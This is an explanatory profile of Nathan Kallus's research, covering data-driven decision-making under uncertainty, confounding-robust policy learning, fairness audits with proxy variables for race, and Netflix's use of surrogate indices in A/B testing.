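# Nathan Kallus: career and research from MIT to Cornell Tech and Netflix

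## Education and first research at Berkeley and MIT, to 2016

Nathan Kallus works in operations research, the mathematical study of how to make good decisions with limited resources and uncertain outcomes. Kallus is an associate professor at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, and a research director at the streaming company Netflix, according to Stanford Data Science's undated profile, *Nathan Kallus*. Two 2026 papers that Kallus co-wrote list the same employers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 19 November 2026) lists Netflix, Cornell University and Cornell Tech, and *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) lists Netflix and Cornell. Neither paper gives an academic rank, so Kallus may have been promoted since the profile was written.

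Kallus earned two bachelor's degrees from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2009, one in mathematics and the other in computer science and engineering, both with top honors, according to a seminar biography from the MIT Operations Research Center (2014). The biography also lists Kallus as a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellow. In 2013 Kallus and a fellow doctoral student, Vishal Gupta, won the MIT center's Best Student Paper Award for "Robust SAA". That year they were also finalists in the student paper competition of INFORMS, the field's professional society, for "Data-Driven Robust Optimization".

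Kallus completed a doctorate in 2015 under Dimitris Bertsimas, then co-director of the center. Bertsimas's *Curriculum Vita* lists Kallus as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT from 2015 to 2016, after which Kallus moved to Cornell. A visiting post at the University of Southern California is less well documented. *Nathan Kallus*, a profile on the business-directory site The Org, mentions it without dates.

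### Some basic ideas

Suppose a shop must decide each week how many copies of a film to stock and what to charge for them. A policy is a rule that maps what the shop knows about a case (recent sales, the season, the release calendar) to an action, here an order and a price. The shop has years of records to learn from, but these data are observational, meaning that the past actions were not assigned at random. A manager had reasons for setting those prices.

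The manager's reasons for setting prices can make the records misleading. If the manager raised prices before public holidays, when people buy more films anyway, the records will show high sales at high prices. A forecasting model fitted to them will predict strong sales whenever the price is high, and a careless reader will conclude that raising the price sells more films. This is confounding, the distortion that occurs when something influences both the action taken and the outcome. If the shop recorded the holidays, it can compare holiday weeks with other holiday weeks. Otherwise the confounding is hidden, and ten more years of the same records would not remove it.

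Causal inference is the attempt to estimate what an action changes, rather than what merely occurs alongside it. With observational data, it always needs some assumption from outside the data. Chou and colleagues point out that even millions of records do not make such an estimate credible unless one can defend the assumptions linking the records to the causal question.

### The thesis

The doctoral thesis, *From Data to Decisions through New Interfaces between Optimization and Statistics*, is 293 pages long. Kallus (2015) begins by observing that data were becoming plentiful, but in many settings nobody yet knew how to turn them into decisions systematically and optimally. Machine learning mostly produced predictions, while optimization mostly took the probabilities as given and looked for the best action. Each of the thesis's three parts combines a piece of statistics with a piece of optimization.

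Part one is about getting from prediction to decision. Its first half presents the method explained below, and its second half covers setting prices from past sales.

Part two of the thesis uses statistical hypothesis tests to protect decisions against the limits of a finite sample. "Robust SAA" belongs to this line of work. Sample average approximation (SAA) chooses the decision that would have had the lowest average cost over the past data. According to the MIT Operations Research Center's *Spring 2014 Seminar Series* (2014), SAA has strong guarantees as the data grow without limit but typically lacks them for finite samples. The thesis develops a variant that has such guarantees in both cases.

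The other half of part two is data-driven robust optimization. A robust method plans for the worst case within an "uncertainty set" of possibilities, and a badly chosen set makes the plan far too cautious. In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014), Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus used hypothesis tests to discard probability distributions inconsistent with the data. This made the sets much smaller while still guaranteeing that the plan meets its constraint with a chosen probability.

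Part three of the thesis is about experiments. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but a single draw can put most of the older patients in one group. Kallus used optimization to divide the subjects instead, and reported that this left mismatches in their recorded characteristics orders of magnitude smaller than randomization does. He also proved that without some assumption about how outcomes depend on those characteristics, there is no balance to aim for.

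### From a forecast to a decision

The method in part one is also the subject of a paper first posted in 2014. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, consider someone who observes the present circumstances x, must choose a decision z, and will then face an uncertain quantity Y, such as demand. The cost is c(z; Y). The ideal decision minimizes the expected cost given x:

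minimize over z: E[ c(z; Y) | X = x ]

Nobody knows the probabilities that this expectation requires. What the decision-maker has is a list of N past cases, each with its circumstances x_i and its outcome y_i. Usually none of them matches today's x exactly. The proposal is to give each past case a weight w_i(x) according to how similar it was to the present, and then to choose the decision that would have done best over the weighted past:

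minimize over z: Σ w_i(x) · c(z; y_i)

Forecasting Y as well as possible and then doing whatever is best if the forecast comes true can lead to a poor decision, as a small example shows. Three past weeks resemble the coming one equally well, and demand in them was 20, 30 and 70 units. Each unit short costs 3 and each unit left over costs 1.

| Order | Cost if demand is 20 | Cost if demand is 30 | Cost if demand is 70 | Total |
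|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 120 | 130 |
| 40 (the average) | 20 | 10 | 90 | 120 |
| 70 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 90 |

The average, 40, is a good forecast, but ordering that amount costs 120 over the three weeks. Ordering 70 costs 90, the lowest possible total. Shortages are so expensive that it is better to stock for the busy week, even though two weeks in three will be quiet. The forecast of 40 leaves out the spread of demand, which is what matters in choosing how much to order.

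The weights also affect the best order. If the busy week were a poorer match for the present, the three cases might get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The weighted cost of ordering 70 would then be 36, against 28 for ordering 30, and the best order would drop to 30.

Bertsimas and Kallus take their weights from existing prediction methods. The simplest is nearest neighbors, which gives a weight of 1/k to each of the k past cases closest to x and zero to the rest. Kernel methods can let the weight decrease gradually with distance. A regression tree splits the past cases into bins using a series of tests on x, such as whether last week's sales were above 100, and gives equal weight to every case in the same bin as the present one. A random forest builds many such trees on random portions of the data and averages their weights. Its trees pick out which parts of x are relevant, so nobody has to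 define "similar" by hand.

For nearest neighbors, kernels and local linear methods, the paper proves that the cost of the chosen decision approaches the best achievable cost as the data grow, under fairly mild conditions. It has no such proof for trees or random forests, which is a little awkward because its authors recommend the random forest version and used it on real data. Their support for it is empirical. In a simulated problem with five warehouses serving twelve locations, the random forest version approached the optimum, while a policy built on point forecasts and one that ignored x settled at worse costs. With fewer than about 64 past cases, the policy that ignored x beat most of the more sophisticated methods, though the random forest did no worse. Other researchers have since built on the approach. "Bootstrap Robust Prescriptive Analytics", for example, starts from it, according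 to the abstract listed on Optimization Online.

### How much the data are worth

Bertsimas and Kallus proposed a counterpart to R² for decisions, which they called the coefficient of prescriptiveness, P. R² measures the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. P compares three average costs on cases not used for fitting: the cost under the method, the cost under a policy that ignores the predictors x, and the cost under perfect foresight.

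P = 1 − (cost of method − cost of perfect foresight) / (cost of ignoring x − cost of perfect foresight)

If ignoring x costs 100, perfect foresight costs 20 and the method costs 40, then P is 0.75, because the method closes three quarters of the gap between ignoring x and perfect foresight. A value near zero can mean that x carries no useful information or that the method uses it badly, and a method that does worse than ignoring x gets a negative score. Even an ideal method will usually fall short of 1, because some uncertainty remains once x is known. In the warehouse simulation, the best possible decisions reached 0.46 even though the features explained only 16 percent of the variation in demand, so weak predictors can still improve decisions substantially.

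The real case came from the distribution arm of an international media company, which asked to remain anonymous. It ships about a billion units a year to some 50,000 retailers and manages their shelves itself. Bertsimas and Kallus restricted the study to video sales in Europe. Most of the cost of a film lies in making it, so the company aimed to sell as many discs as possible in limited shelf space. Every copy of a slow seller takes the place of something that might have sold out. New releases are the hardest to stock well, because they have no sales history in the shops and can account for a large share of a week's sales.

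The data combined four years of the company's sales and inventory records with information from the film sites IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and with Google search volumes by region, giving 91 numerical features per case. The number of people who had rated a film on IMDb had a correlation of 0.25 with its first-week disc sales, compared with 0.02 for the rating they gave it. The records showed sales rather than demand, because when a shop sold out, nobody knew how many more copies it could have sold. The researchers corrected the weights for this with a version of the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for incomplete observations.

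They then replayed 150 weeks, from December 2011 to November 2014, using only earlier data to choose each week's stock. P averaged 0.88 across just under 20,000 locations. The baseline ignored the 91 features but accounted for how long each title had been on sale, so it was not a weak one. At four locations examined individually, the method scored between 0.85 and 0.90, while a policy that used the same random forest only for point forecasts scored between 0.40 and 0.57. The data therefore helped even when used only for point forecasts, and properly accounting for uncertainty nearly doubled the gain.

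This is a strong result, but it has limits. The 88 percent is a share of the gap between the baseline and perfect foresight, not an increase in sales. Confidentiality kept the actual sales figures out of the paper, so a reader cannot work out what the improvement was worth in discs or money. The test also replayed old records, and no shop received different stock. To score it fairly despite the missing demand figures, the researchers treated each shop as having a quarter of its real shelf capacity. It is hard to guess what P would be at full capacity.

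### When the decision changes the outcome

Everything so far assumes that the decision affects the cost but not Y. This is reasonable for stock levels, because the number of copies on a shelf probably has little effect on how many people want the film. It is false for prices, since a higher price reduces demand. The past weeks most similar to the present one may all have had a different price from the one being considered, so their demand figures may not show what demand would be at that price.

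Bertsimas and Kallus extend the method by treating the price as part of the circumstances. The shop evaluates a price of 15 by giving most weight to past weeks that resembled this one and had a price near 15, and it uses a different set of weeks to evaluate a price of 20. The convergence proof for this version assumes that prices varied among similar weeks, since otherwise there would be no different prices to compare.

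It also needs a stronger assumption, known as ignorability. Among past cases with the same recorded x, the price charged must be unrelated to what demand would have been at each possible price. This means x has to include everything relevant to demand that influenced the manager's choice. If it does not, the extension fails with no sign of the failure in the records, because many different demand curves can fit those records equally well while implying different best prices.

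The paper argues that ignorability is particularly defensible in business settings because managers can act only on what they can observe, so a company that records what its managers observed will satisfy the condition. The logic is sound, but recording everything managers observe is difficult. For example, a manager who hears about a street festival from a supplier and raises the price that week has used information that no database contains.

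Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, were more doubtful about the assumption. They noted that data often lack the features needed to assess causal effects, and that firms commonly proceed anyway, judging each price by what a model predicts from the occasions when it was charged. They derived limits on how much this practice can lose, even when the best price cannot be determined from the data, and devised a statistical test for whether a chosen price could be optimal once its causal effect is taken into account. Using data on loan interest rates, they found that the practice can work well, with some critical limitations. In his thesis, Kallus had written more bluntly that the common approach to pricing "leaves money on the table".

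## Cornell Tech from 2016: hidden confounding and fairness

Kallus moved to Cornell in 2016, in July according to The Org, which is not a strong source. The Org also dates the associate professorship to that month, but it probably paired the current title with the start date, since new faculty usually start as assistant professors. The date of the promotion is unclear. By 2018 Kallus's papers listed both the School of Operations Research and Information Engineering and Cornell Tech as affiliations. National Science Foundation grant 1656996 supported the two 2018 papers discussed below.

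Much of Kallus's work from these years concerns records with something missing. A hospital database leaves out things the doctor noticed, a lender's files may leave out race, and police records of street stops leave out everyone the police did not stop. Kallus worked on these gaps with two Cornell doctoral students, Angela Zhou and Xiaojie Mao, both now professors. They usually worked out which answers were consistent with the data, then asked which decisions would still be safe.

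### Learning from confounded records

The pricing method that Kallus developed with Bertsimas relied on ignorability, the assumption that there is no hidden confounding. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) take the view that observational data nearly always violate this assumption to some degree. A policy learned as if the assumption held may exploit effects that do not exist, and so do more harm than the practice it replaces.

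Their main example is hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies had suggested that it protects women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it after menopause to prevent the disease. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomized trial in parallel. In the observational study, heart disease was 40 to 50 percent less common among women who took hormones. In the trial, it was so much more common among women given hormones that the investigators had to stop that arm early. Prescriptions later fell by 80 percent. One widely discussed explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, habits the records did not capture.

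The method builds on a standard technique called inverse propensity weighting. If one in four patients of a certain kind received a drug, each of those who did gets a weight of 4, to stand in for all four. This corrects for the fact that doctors treat some kinds of patient more often than others, but only for differences that appear in the records. Call the probability of treatment estimated from the records ẽ, and the true probability, which also depends on hidden factors, e. Kallus and Zhou limit how far apart the two can be, using a number Γ (gamma) that is at least 1:

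1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] ÷ [ẽ / (1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ

The quantities in square brackets are odds, so hidden factors can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If W is the usual weight, 1/ẽ, the true weight lies between 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1).

Suppose the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1 and Γ is 2. The true odds then lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so the true probability is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the weight is between 1.5 and 3. The range is much wider for unusual treatments. If only one patient in ten appears to get the drug, the usual weight is 10, but the true one could be anywhere from 5.5 to 19.

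The next step is to find the weights within these ranges that make a proposed policy look worst compared with current practice. Suppose what looks like a coin toss decided which of four similar patients took a drug. The two who took it had losses of 2 and 8 (lower is better), and the two who did not had losses of 6 and 10. The proposed policy is to treat everyone, and current practice is to treat no one. The worst case gives the most weight to the loss of 8 among the treated patients and the loss of 6 among the untreated.

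| Γ | Average loss with the drug, at worst | Average loss without it, at best | Change from treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |

When Γ is 2, the drug is still better whatever the hidden factors are. When Γ is 4, confounding could explain the entire advantage, and at higher values treating everyone might do harm.

These averages divide by the sum of the weights. Without this division, the method would be needlessly conservative, because it would allow for hidden factors that raise every weight equally and so don't change which policy is better.

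Kallus and Zhou then search a family of policies, such as decision trees of limited depth, for the one with the best worst case. The family can include current practice, whose difference from itself is always zero, so the best worst case is never above zero. If it is below zero, the chosen policy improves on current practice under every pattern of confounding that Γ allows. That policy will usually depart from current practice only for the kinds of patient where the evidence for a change is strong enough to hold up under that much confounding.

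They prove that the true result can exceed the calculated worst case only by an amount that shrinks as the data grow. The proof assumes that the true weights lie within the ranges, that losses are bounded, and that every patient has a real chance of receiving each treatment.

Finding the worst weights for a single policy takes little more than sorting the patients, because every weight is at one end of its range. Searching over policies is harder. The search alternates between finding the worst weights and adjusting the policy slightly. It can end at a policy that is not the best available, so in their later simulations the researchers restarted it from 15 random points. They also offer a less cautious version that limits the total error in the weights, for cases where hidden factors affect only some of the patients.

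### The experiments

In a simulation where the right answer was known, the standard methods did worse than treating no one, while the robust method did better over a range of Γ. At very high values of Γ, the robust method treated almost no one. In 2018, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Kallus and Zhou presented a version that gave the true amount of confounding as log Γ = 1.5, or Γ of about 4.5, and reported the best results there. The 2019 revision gives Γ itself as 1.5, which agrees with the simulation's formulas. If the revision is correct, the best setting in the 2018 test was about three times the true level, and the apparent match was a coincidence.

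A second test in the conference version used data from the International Stroke Trial, which had assigned treatment at random. The researchers took 7,233 patients from the trial, a third of whom had received high-dose heparin as well as aspirin and the rest aspirin alone. Heparin was harmful overall, adding 0.13 to the average loss, a composite score of deaths, further strokes and other outcomes. The researchers then created confounding by removing the heparin patients with the worst 10 percent of outcomes and the aspirin-only patients with the best 10 percent. They learned policies from the remaining patients, about 2,430 in each of ten draws, and scored the policies on patients they had set aside.

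At low Γ, the robust method did about as well as ordinary weighting. As Γ rose, it began to do better than giving no one heparin. With Γ between roughly 1.35 and 1.65, it identified between 1 and 20 percent of patients as candidates for heparin. These patients tended to have a worse predicted chance of survival, although that prediction was not an input to the method. With Γ above about 2.5, it assigned treatment to only five or six patients.

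Kallus and Zhou concluded that the method treated exactly the patients who stood to benefit, which overstates the evidence. The systematic review they cite found little benefit from heparin in general and a lack of evidence for the patients at highest risk. It did not show that heparin helps those patients. The theoretical guarantee also did not cover this test, because removing every treated patient with a very bad outcome is more extreme than any finite Γ allows. The method's good performance is encouraging, but the result is purely empirical.

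The 2019 revision replaced the stroke study with the hormone data, which was a better test in one way because the confounding was real. The researchers learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the randomized trial. However, the outcome was partly artificial. It was systolic blood pressure minus a bonus for treatment, which they varied from 0.5 to 1.5 to represent relief from menopausal symptoms.

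When the bonus was between about 0.7 and 1, treatment helped some women and harmed others. The ordinary methods did harm overall, while the robust method improved on treating no one at moderate values of Γ, mostly by treating younger women. When the bonus was small, the best policy was probably to treat no one, which is roughly what the robust method did. When the bonus was large, nearly everyone benefited from treatment, and ordinary weighting did better because the robust method treated too few women. Someone choosing between the two methods would not know in advance which case applied.

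### Who chooses Γ?

The data cannot reveal Γ, so the method replaces one untestable assumption, that there is no hidden confounding, with another about how much there is. Kallus and Zhou accept this limitation. They add that if nothing is known about the hidden factors, Γ should be set to infinity, and then no policy can be guaranteed to give a strict improvement.

They reply that practitioners usually know something about what the records leave out. A practitioner can drop a recorded variable, such as age, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and then judge whether some unrecorded factor could matter as much as age does. A practitioner can also look for a lower limit on Γ. If the data seem to show a treatment affecting something it cannot affect, Γ must be at least large enough to explain that false effect. Where doubt remains, they advise choosing a larger Γ.

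In the hormone data, dropping any one of most variables changed the odds by a factor between about 0.8 and 1.2, though dropping a strong predictor such as age changed them more. Kallus and Zhou therefore compared policies learned under different values of Γ. A policy learned with Γ at 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy learned at 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and lost little benefit if there was less confounding than that.

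This is a reasonable way to organize the judgment, but someone still has to make it. A hidden factor need not resemble the recorded ones, and the range of 0.8 to 1.2 is relevant only if nothing hidden matters as much as age. It is hard to be sure of that here, because a woman's general attitude to her health might well strongly influence whether she chooses hormones. Still, a doctor can argue much more usefully about whether a factor as important as age is missing than about whether the records are perfect, which they never are.

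Other researchers were still working on the same problem in 2025 and 2026. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the same limit on the odds and includes a detailed comparison with Kallus and Zhou's method. Jin, Xu and colleagues also use this limit in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) and derive direct formulas for the worst case. They combine weighting with predictions of the outcome, an approach known as doubly robust estimation. Kallus and Zhou had proposed a doubly robust version as future work in 2019.

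### Measuring discrimination without recording race

A protected class is a group, such as one defined by race or sex, that the law shields from discrimination. A lender's algorithm can ignore race and still approve one group much less often than another, and US law may treat this as a form of discrimination called "disparate impact". To check for it, an auditor has to know each person's protected class. Yet US lenders are not allowed to collect race and ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although they can for mortgages. Health insurers also lack this information for most of their members.

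Auditors therefore guess people's race from other information. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census data to estimate the probability that someone with a given surname and address belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) show that an auditor who guesses race from surnames and addresses generally cannot determine the size of a disparity, even with unlimited data. The auditor has one set of records that links surnames and addresses to loan decisions and another that links them to race, but neither links race to loan decisions.

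Suppose an area has 100 applicants, of whom 50 belong to one group and 80 are approved. The group's approval rate was 60 percent (30 of 50) if all 20 rejections fell on it, and 100 percent if none did. The rate for everyone else moves the opposite way, so the gap could be 40 points in either direction. Ten times as many applicants in the same proportions would give the same range.

To get a single figure, the auditor might assume that, among people with the same surname and address, race has nothing to do with approval. Both groups in the example would then have a rate of 80 percent. This removes the uncertainty, but it also assumes away any discrimination between neighbors, which may be what the auditor is looking for. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic because a surname and an address are unlikely to account for every connection between race and a lending decision.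 Another common practice is to assign each person to the most probable group and then count. Kallus and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this tends to overstate the disparity in mortgage data.

They propose reporting the whole range of disparities that the two sets of records allow, and they give methods for calculating the narrowest range that is certain to include the true disparity. The range is narrower when the proxies, the variables that stand in for race, predict race well. If 95 of the 100 applicants belonged to the group, its approval rate would have to be between 79 and 84 percent. Proxies that predict the decision well also narrow the range. If the lender approved everyone in an area, every group's approval rate there would be 100 percent.

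They tried this on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where applicants had stated their race, so the true disparities were known. The main sample had 14,903 applications from White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. The proxies were county, income, or both. All of the ranges contained the true figure, but they were wide, and when one group was compared with the rest, none could rule out a disparity of zero. County was more informative than income, and using both was hardly better than using county alone. Adding an assumption that the relationships change smoothly with income narrowed the income-only range. The narrower range indicated that the approval rate for White applicants was higher than the rate for Black applicants or about the same, but the size of any gap remained very uncertain.

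The second case was more encouraging. It used records of 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly from person to person. The researchers built a standard dosing algorithm and measured how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. As proxies for race, they used genetic variants, current medications, or both. The genetic proxies alone were enough to show that the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose than other patients who did. Both sets of proxies together also showed that it was more likely to identify Black patients who needed a high dose than the rest, but they did not settle the direct comparison between White and Black patients.

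A single figure estimated from proxies therefore depends on the auditor's assumptions about race and approval as well as the data, and another auditor could defend a different figure. A range that excludes zero is much stronger evidence of a disparity because it does not depend on those assumptions. If the range includes zero, the proxies are too weak to show whether the lender's approval rates differ by race.

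However, the mortgage results do not establish how wide the range would be in a real surname-based audit. The public mortgage records contain no surnames, so the researchers could not test that method, and surnames might narrow the range considerably. The results also do not prove that the Ally Bank analysis was wrong.

### Fairness adjustments on biased data

Even when data include race, they may not represent the people an algorithm will be used on. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied the common practice of making an algorithm fairer by setting a different threshold for each group so that error rates are equal. They proved that if past decisions gave one group less benefit of the doubt when selecting who entered the data, then under certain conditions the adjusted algorithm will still disadvantage that group in the wider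 population. Their real-world example was New York's "stop, question and frisk" program, in which police could briefly detain and search people on reasonable suspicion. The police department recorded most stops, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts the data at about a million records. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict whether a search would find an illegal weapon, and adjusted it so that, among people who had been stopped, it would wrongly target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the rate was still 11 percent for non-Hispanic White people, but it rose to 14 percent for Black people, 15 percent for Black Hispanic people, 16 percent for other groups and 20 percent for White Hispanic people. These figures are estimates, since no one has data on searches that never happened. They are based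 on the assumption that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble those they did not, which seems doubtful when officers choose whom to stop because of how they look or behave.

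## Netflix research and the Cornell group since 2020

Much of Kallus's early Cornell work dealt with observational data, in which actions were not assigned at random. Netflix routinely runs randomized experiments, but they usually end long before anyone can see whether subscribers stay.

According to The Org, which is a weak source for the date, Kallus started at Netflix in December 2020 and leads the Machine Learning and Inference Research team. A copy of Kallus's home page that the web index NetAtlas stored in December 2025 gives the same team and the title of research director. The Org also lists an earlier, undated post as a senior research scientist at Cuebiq, a location-data company, where Kallus worked on causal machine learning.

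According to Netflix's undated job advertisement *Research Scientist (L4)*, the team studies fundamental questions tied to the company's most important challenges and works with other departments to apply the answers. Its members also publish, speak at conferences and mentor interns. Some papers are explained more plainly on the company's technology blog. Kallus co-wrote one such post, *Improve Your Next Experiment by Learning Better Proxy Metrics From Past Experiments* (2024), with Bibaut, Chou and others.

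Stanford Data Science's profile of Kallus lists his Cornell and Netflix posts but not how he divides his time between them. The two jobs overlap somewhat. His Netflix papers often list Cornell as well, and at least one member of his Cornell group, Kaiwen Wang, has also worked at Netflix.

### Short tests and long-run effects

An A/B test assigns users at random to versions of a product and compares the results. A streaming company would like to know which version keeps people subscribing for years, but typical tests at online platforms last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Kallus co-wrote the report, which covers a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

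Waiting longer would not entirely solve the problem. Kallus's Netflix colleague Winston Chou points out in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) that a company can see who has canceled by the end of a test, but that most changes affect cancellations so little that only a very large test could detect the effect.

Companies therefore use surrogate outcomes, which they measure early in place of the later outcome they care about. A surrogate index combines one or more of these into a prediction of the later outcome. Analysts fit the index to past users whose later outcomes they know, apply it to everyone in the new test, and compare the average predictions for the test's two groups. Suppose that among past subscribers, each extra hour of weekly viewing goes with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of still subscribing a year later. If a new home page raises weekly viewing by half an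 hour, the index predicts a 1-point rise in retention.

This prediction is correct only if the change affects the later outcome entirely through the early measures. If the new home page also irritates people who keep watching for now but cancel in the spring, their viewing hours will not show it.

The link between viewing and retention must also be causal, with no hidden confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives free time as an example of a confounder. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. If free time accounts for half of the 2 points, the new home page will raise retention by only half a point.

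The index can even show an effect in the wrong direction, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A change might greatly increase viewing among people who would never cancel and slightly reduce it among people close to canceling. Average viewing would then rise while retention fell.

### Two weeks against two months

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao, Kallus and two co-authors examined how often an early prediction would have led Netflix to a different decision. They used 200 tests of personalization algorithms with a total of 1,098 test arms, each a version that Netflix compared with the existing one.

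The outcome was a daily measure, which the paper does not name, averaged over the 63 days after a user entered the test. The surrogate index used the same measure on the first 14 days only:

predicted 63-day average = b₀ + b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + … + b₁₄Y₁₄

Here Y₁ is the user's figure on day 1, and the b's are weights. The researchers estimated the weights in two ways, from the same users' behavior before the test and from users in a similar test. Both versions matched the direct 63-day measurement on average.

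For each arm, the researchers then compared the statistical conclusion from the index with the one from direct measurement. The two conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time. This is less impressive given that about 79 percent of the arms had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, so always answering "no significant effect" would have been right that often.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that about 86.5 percent of the early results were not significant, against 79 percent of the later ones. Given that 7.5-point difference, the early and later conclusions could have agreed at most 92.5 percent of the time.

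The results for launch decisions are more informative. They assume that Netflix launches every version with a significant positive effect. If Netflix had used the index to decide, 79 percent of the versions it launched would also have passed this test at 63 days, and it would have launched 65 percent of all the versions that passed at 63 days. So for every 100 versions that passed at 63 days, Netflix would have launched about 82 versions, of which 65 passed and 17 did not. None of the launched versions would have proved significantly harmful at 63 days.

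Two-week tests miss a third of the good versions, but Zhang and colleagues argue that their speed makes up for this. Netflix would need about 53 percent more tests to get the same gains, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could increase their number by up to 300 percent. The researchers assume that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones, that the gains add up, and that extra tests cost little. They also treat all good versions as equally valuable, which probably understates the case for short tests, since large effects are the easiest to detect early.

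The study is good evidence that two weeks of data can often replace two months, but much weaker evidence that they can replace years. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent.

Participants in the 2026 workshop generally thought that effects seldom change direction over time, and that it is hard to find a better predictor of a later outcome than the same outcome measured early. But they knew of exceptions. When Facebook sent only its more relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but up after three months. A company relying on a short test might have rejected both changes. Sigerson and colleagues add that there is little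 systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, partly because long tests are expensive.

### Learning surrogates from past experiments

If free time distorts the link between viewing and retention, researchers can use past experiments to avoid the distortion. Random assignment gives the two groups in a test about the same free time on average, so if viewing and retention both rise in one group, free time is not the explanation.

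Suppose one past test raised weekly viewing by 1 hour and retention by 1 point, and another raised them by 2 hours and 2 points. An extra hour then seems to raise retention by 1 point, not the 2 points estimated from the ordinary records, so the new home page should raise retention by half a point. Statisticians call random assignment an instrument here because it changes the early measure, is unrelated to the hidden factors, and affects the later outcome only through the early measure.

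Bibaut and colleagues allow the relationship to take almost any shape. They look for a function h that turns the early measures S into a prediction of the later outcome Y and whose errors average zero in every past test arm A:

E[ Y − h(S) | A ] = 0

An obvious approach is to compute the average error in each arm, square it, and choose the h that makes these squares as small as possible overall. This fails when the effects are small compared with the chance variation in each test. With n users in an arm, the squared average error is too large by an amount that depends on chance:

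expected squared average = (true average error)² + (variance of the errors) / n

The second term is smallest for the h that best predicts Y from S among individual users, which is the confounded relationship the method was supposed to avoid. Adding more tests does not help, because n stays the same. Sigerson and colleagues describe a demonstration in which analysts shuffle the group labels in old tests, so that no real effects exist, and still find a strong relationship between the "effects" on viewing and on retention. A group that happens to contain more people with free time will do better on both.

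The solution is to split the users in each arm randomly into two halves, compute the average error in each half, and multiply the two averages instead of squaring one. An accidental surplus of people with free time in one half is unrelated to who is in the other half, so the chance errors cancel out over many tests. Bibaut and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the estimated h approaches a correct one as the number of tests grows.

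Because the number of past tests is limited, several functions may satisfy the condition, but the average effect of a new change can sometimes still have a single answer. In the abstract of a 2024 talk in Toronto, *Debiased Inference on Functionals of Inverse Problems*, Kallus describes how to estimate such averages reliably by solving a second, related problem. The estimate is accurate if either problem is sufficiently well behaved, even if the analyst does not know which one is. Bibaut and colleagues also extend the method to cases where the early measures carry only part of the effect. Under further assumptions, they use some of the measures to capture that part and others as indirect evidence about the rest.

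Kallus returned to the subject in an invited talk, *Learning Surrogate Indices from Historical A/Bs*, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference on December 6, 2025.

Bibaut and colleagues justify the method with an example in which they assume that the hidden factors and the early measures have separate effects on the later outcome that add together. For streaming, this means that an extra hour of viewing affects the retention of a busy person as much as that of someone with plenty of free time. This is unlikely to be exactly true, and how much the error matters probably varies by product.

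Past tests also have to resemble the new one. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 in the same way. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so their archives contain few long tests with such effects. And a permanent change continues to affect people after the test ends, which violates the usual assumption about surrogates. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus addressed this problem in a 2024 conference paper (listed in ML Anthology's *Kallus, Nathan*). The workshop's participants still concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

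Netflix uses a simpler version. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) presents methods for linear relationships, which the company used to build a new decision metric, a weighted sum of several early measures. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) then used 123 past tests to estimate how much the company's main metric would have gained under the new decision metric and the old one. The new metric did better, and Netflix adopted it. By the time of the paper, the company had computed it for 257 tests. According to Chou's résumé, the paper won a best paper award at KDD 2025, a data-mining conference.

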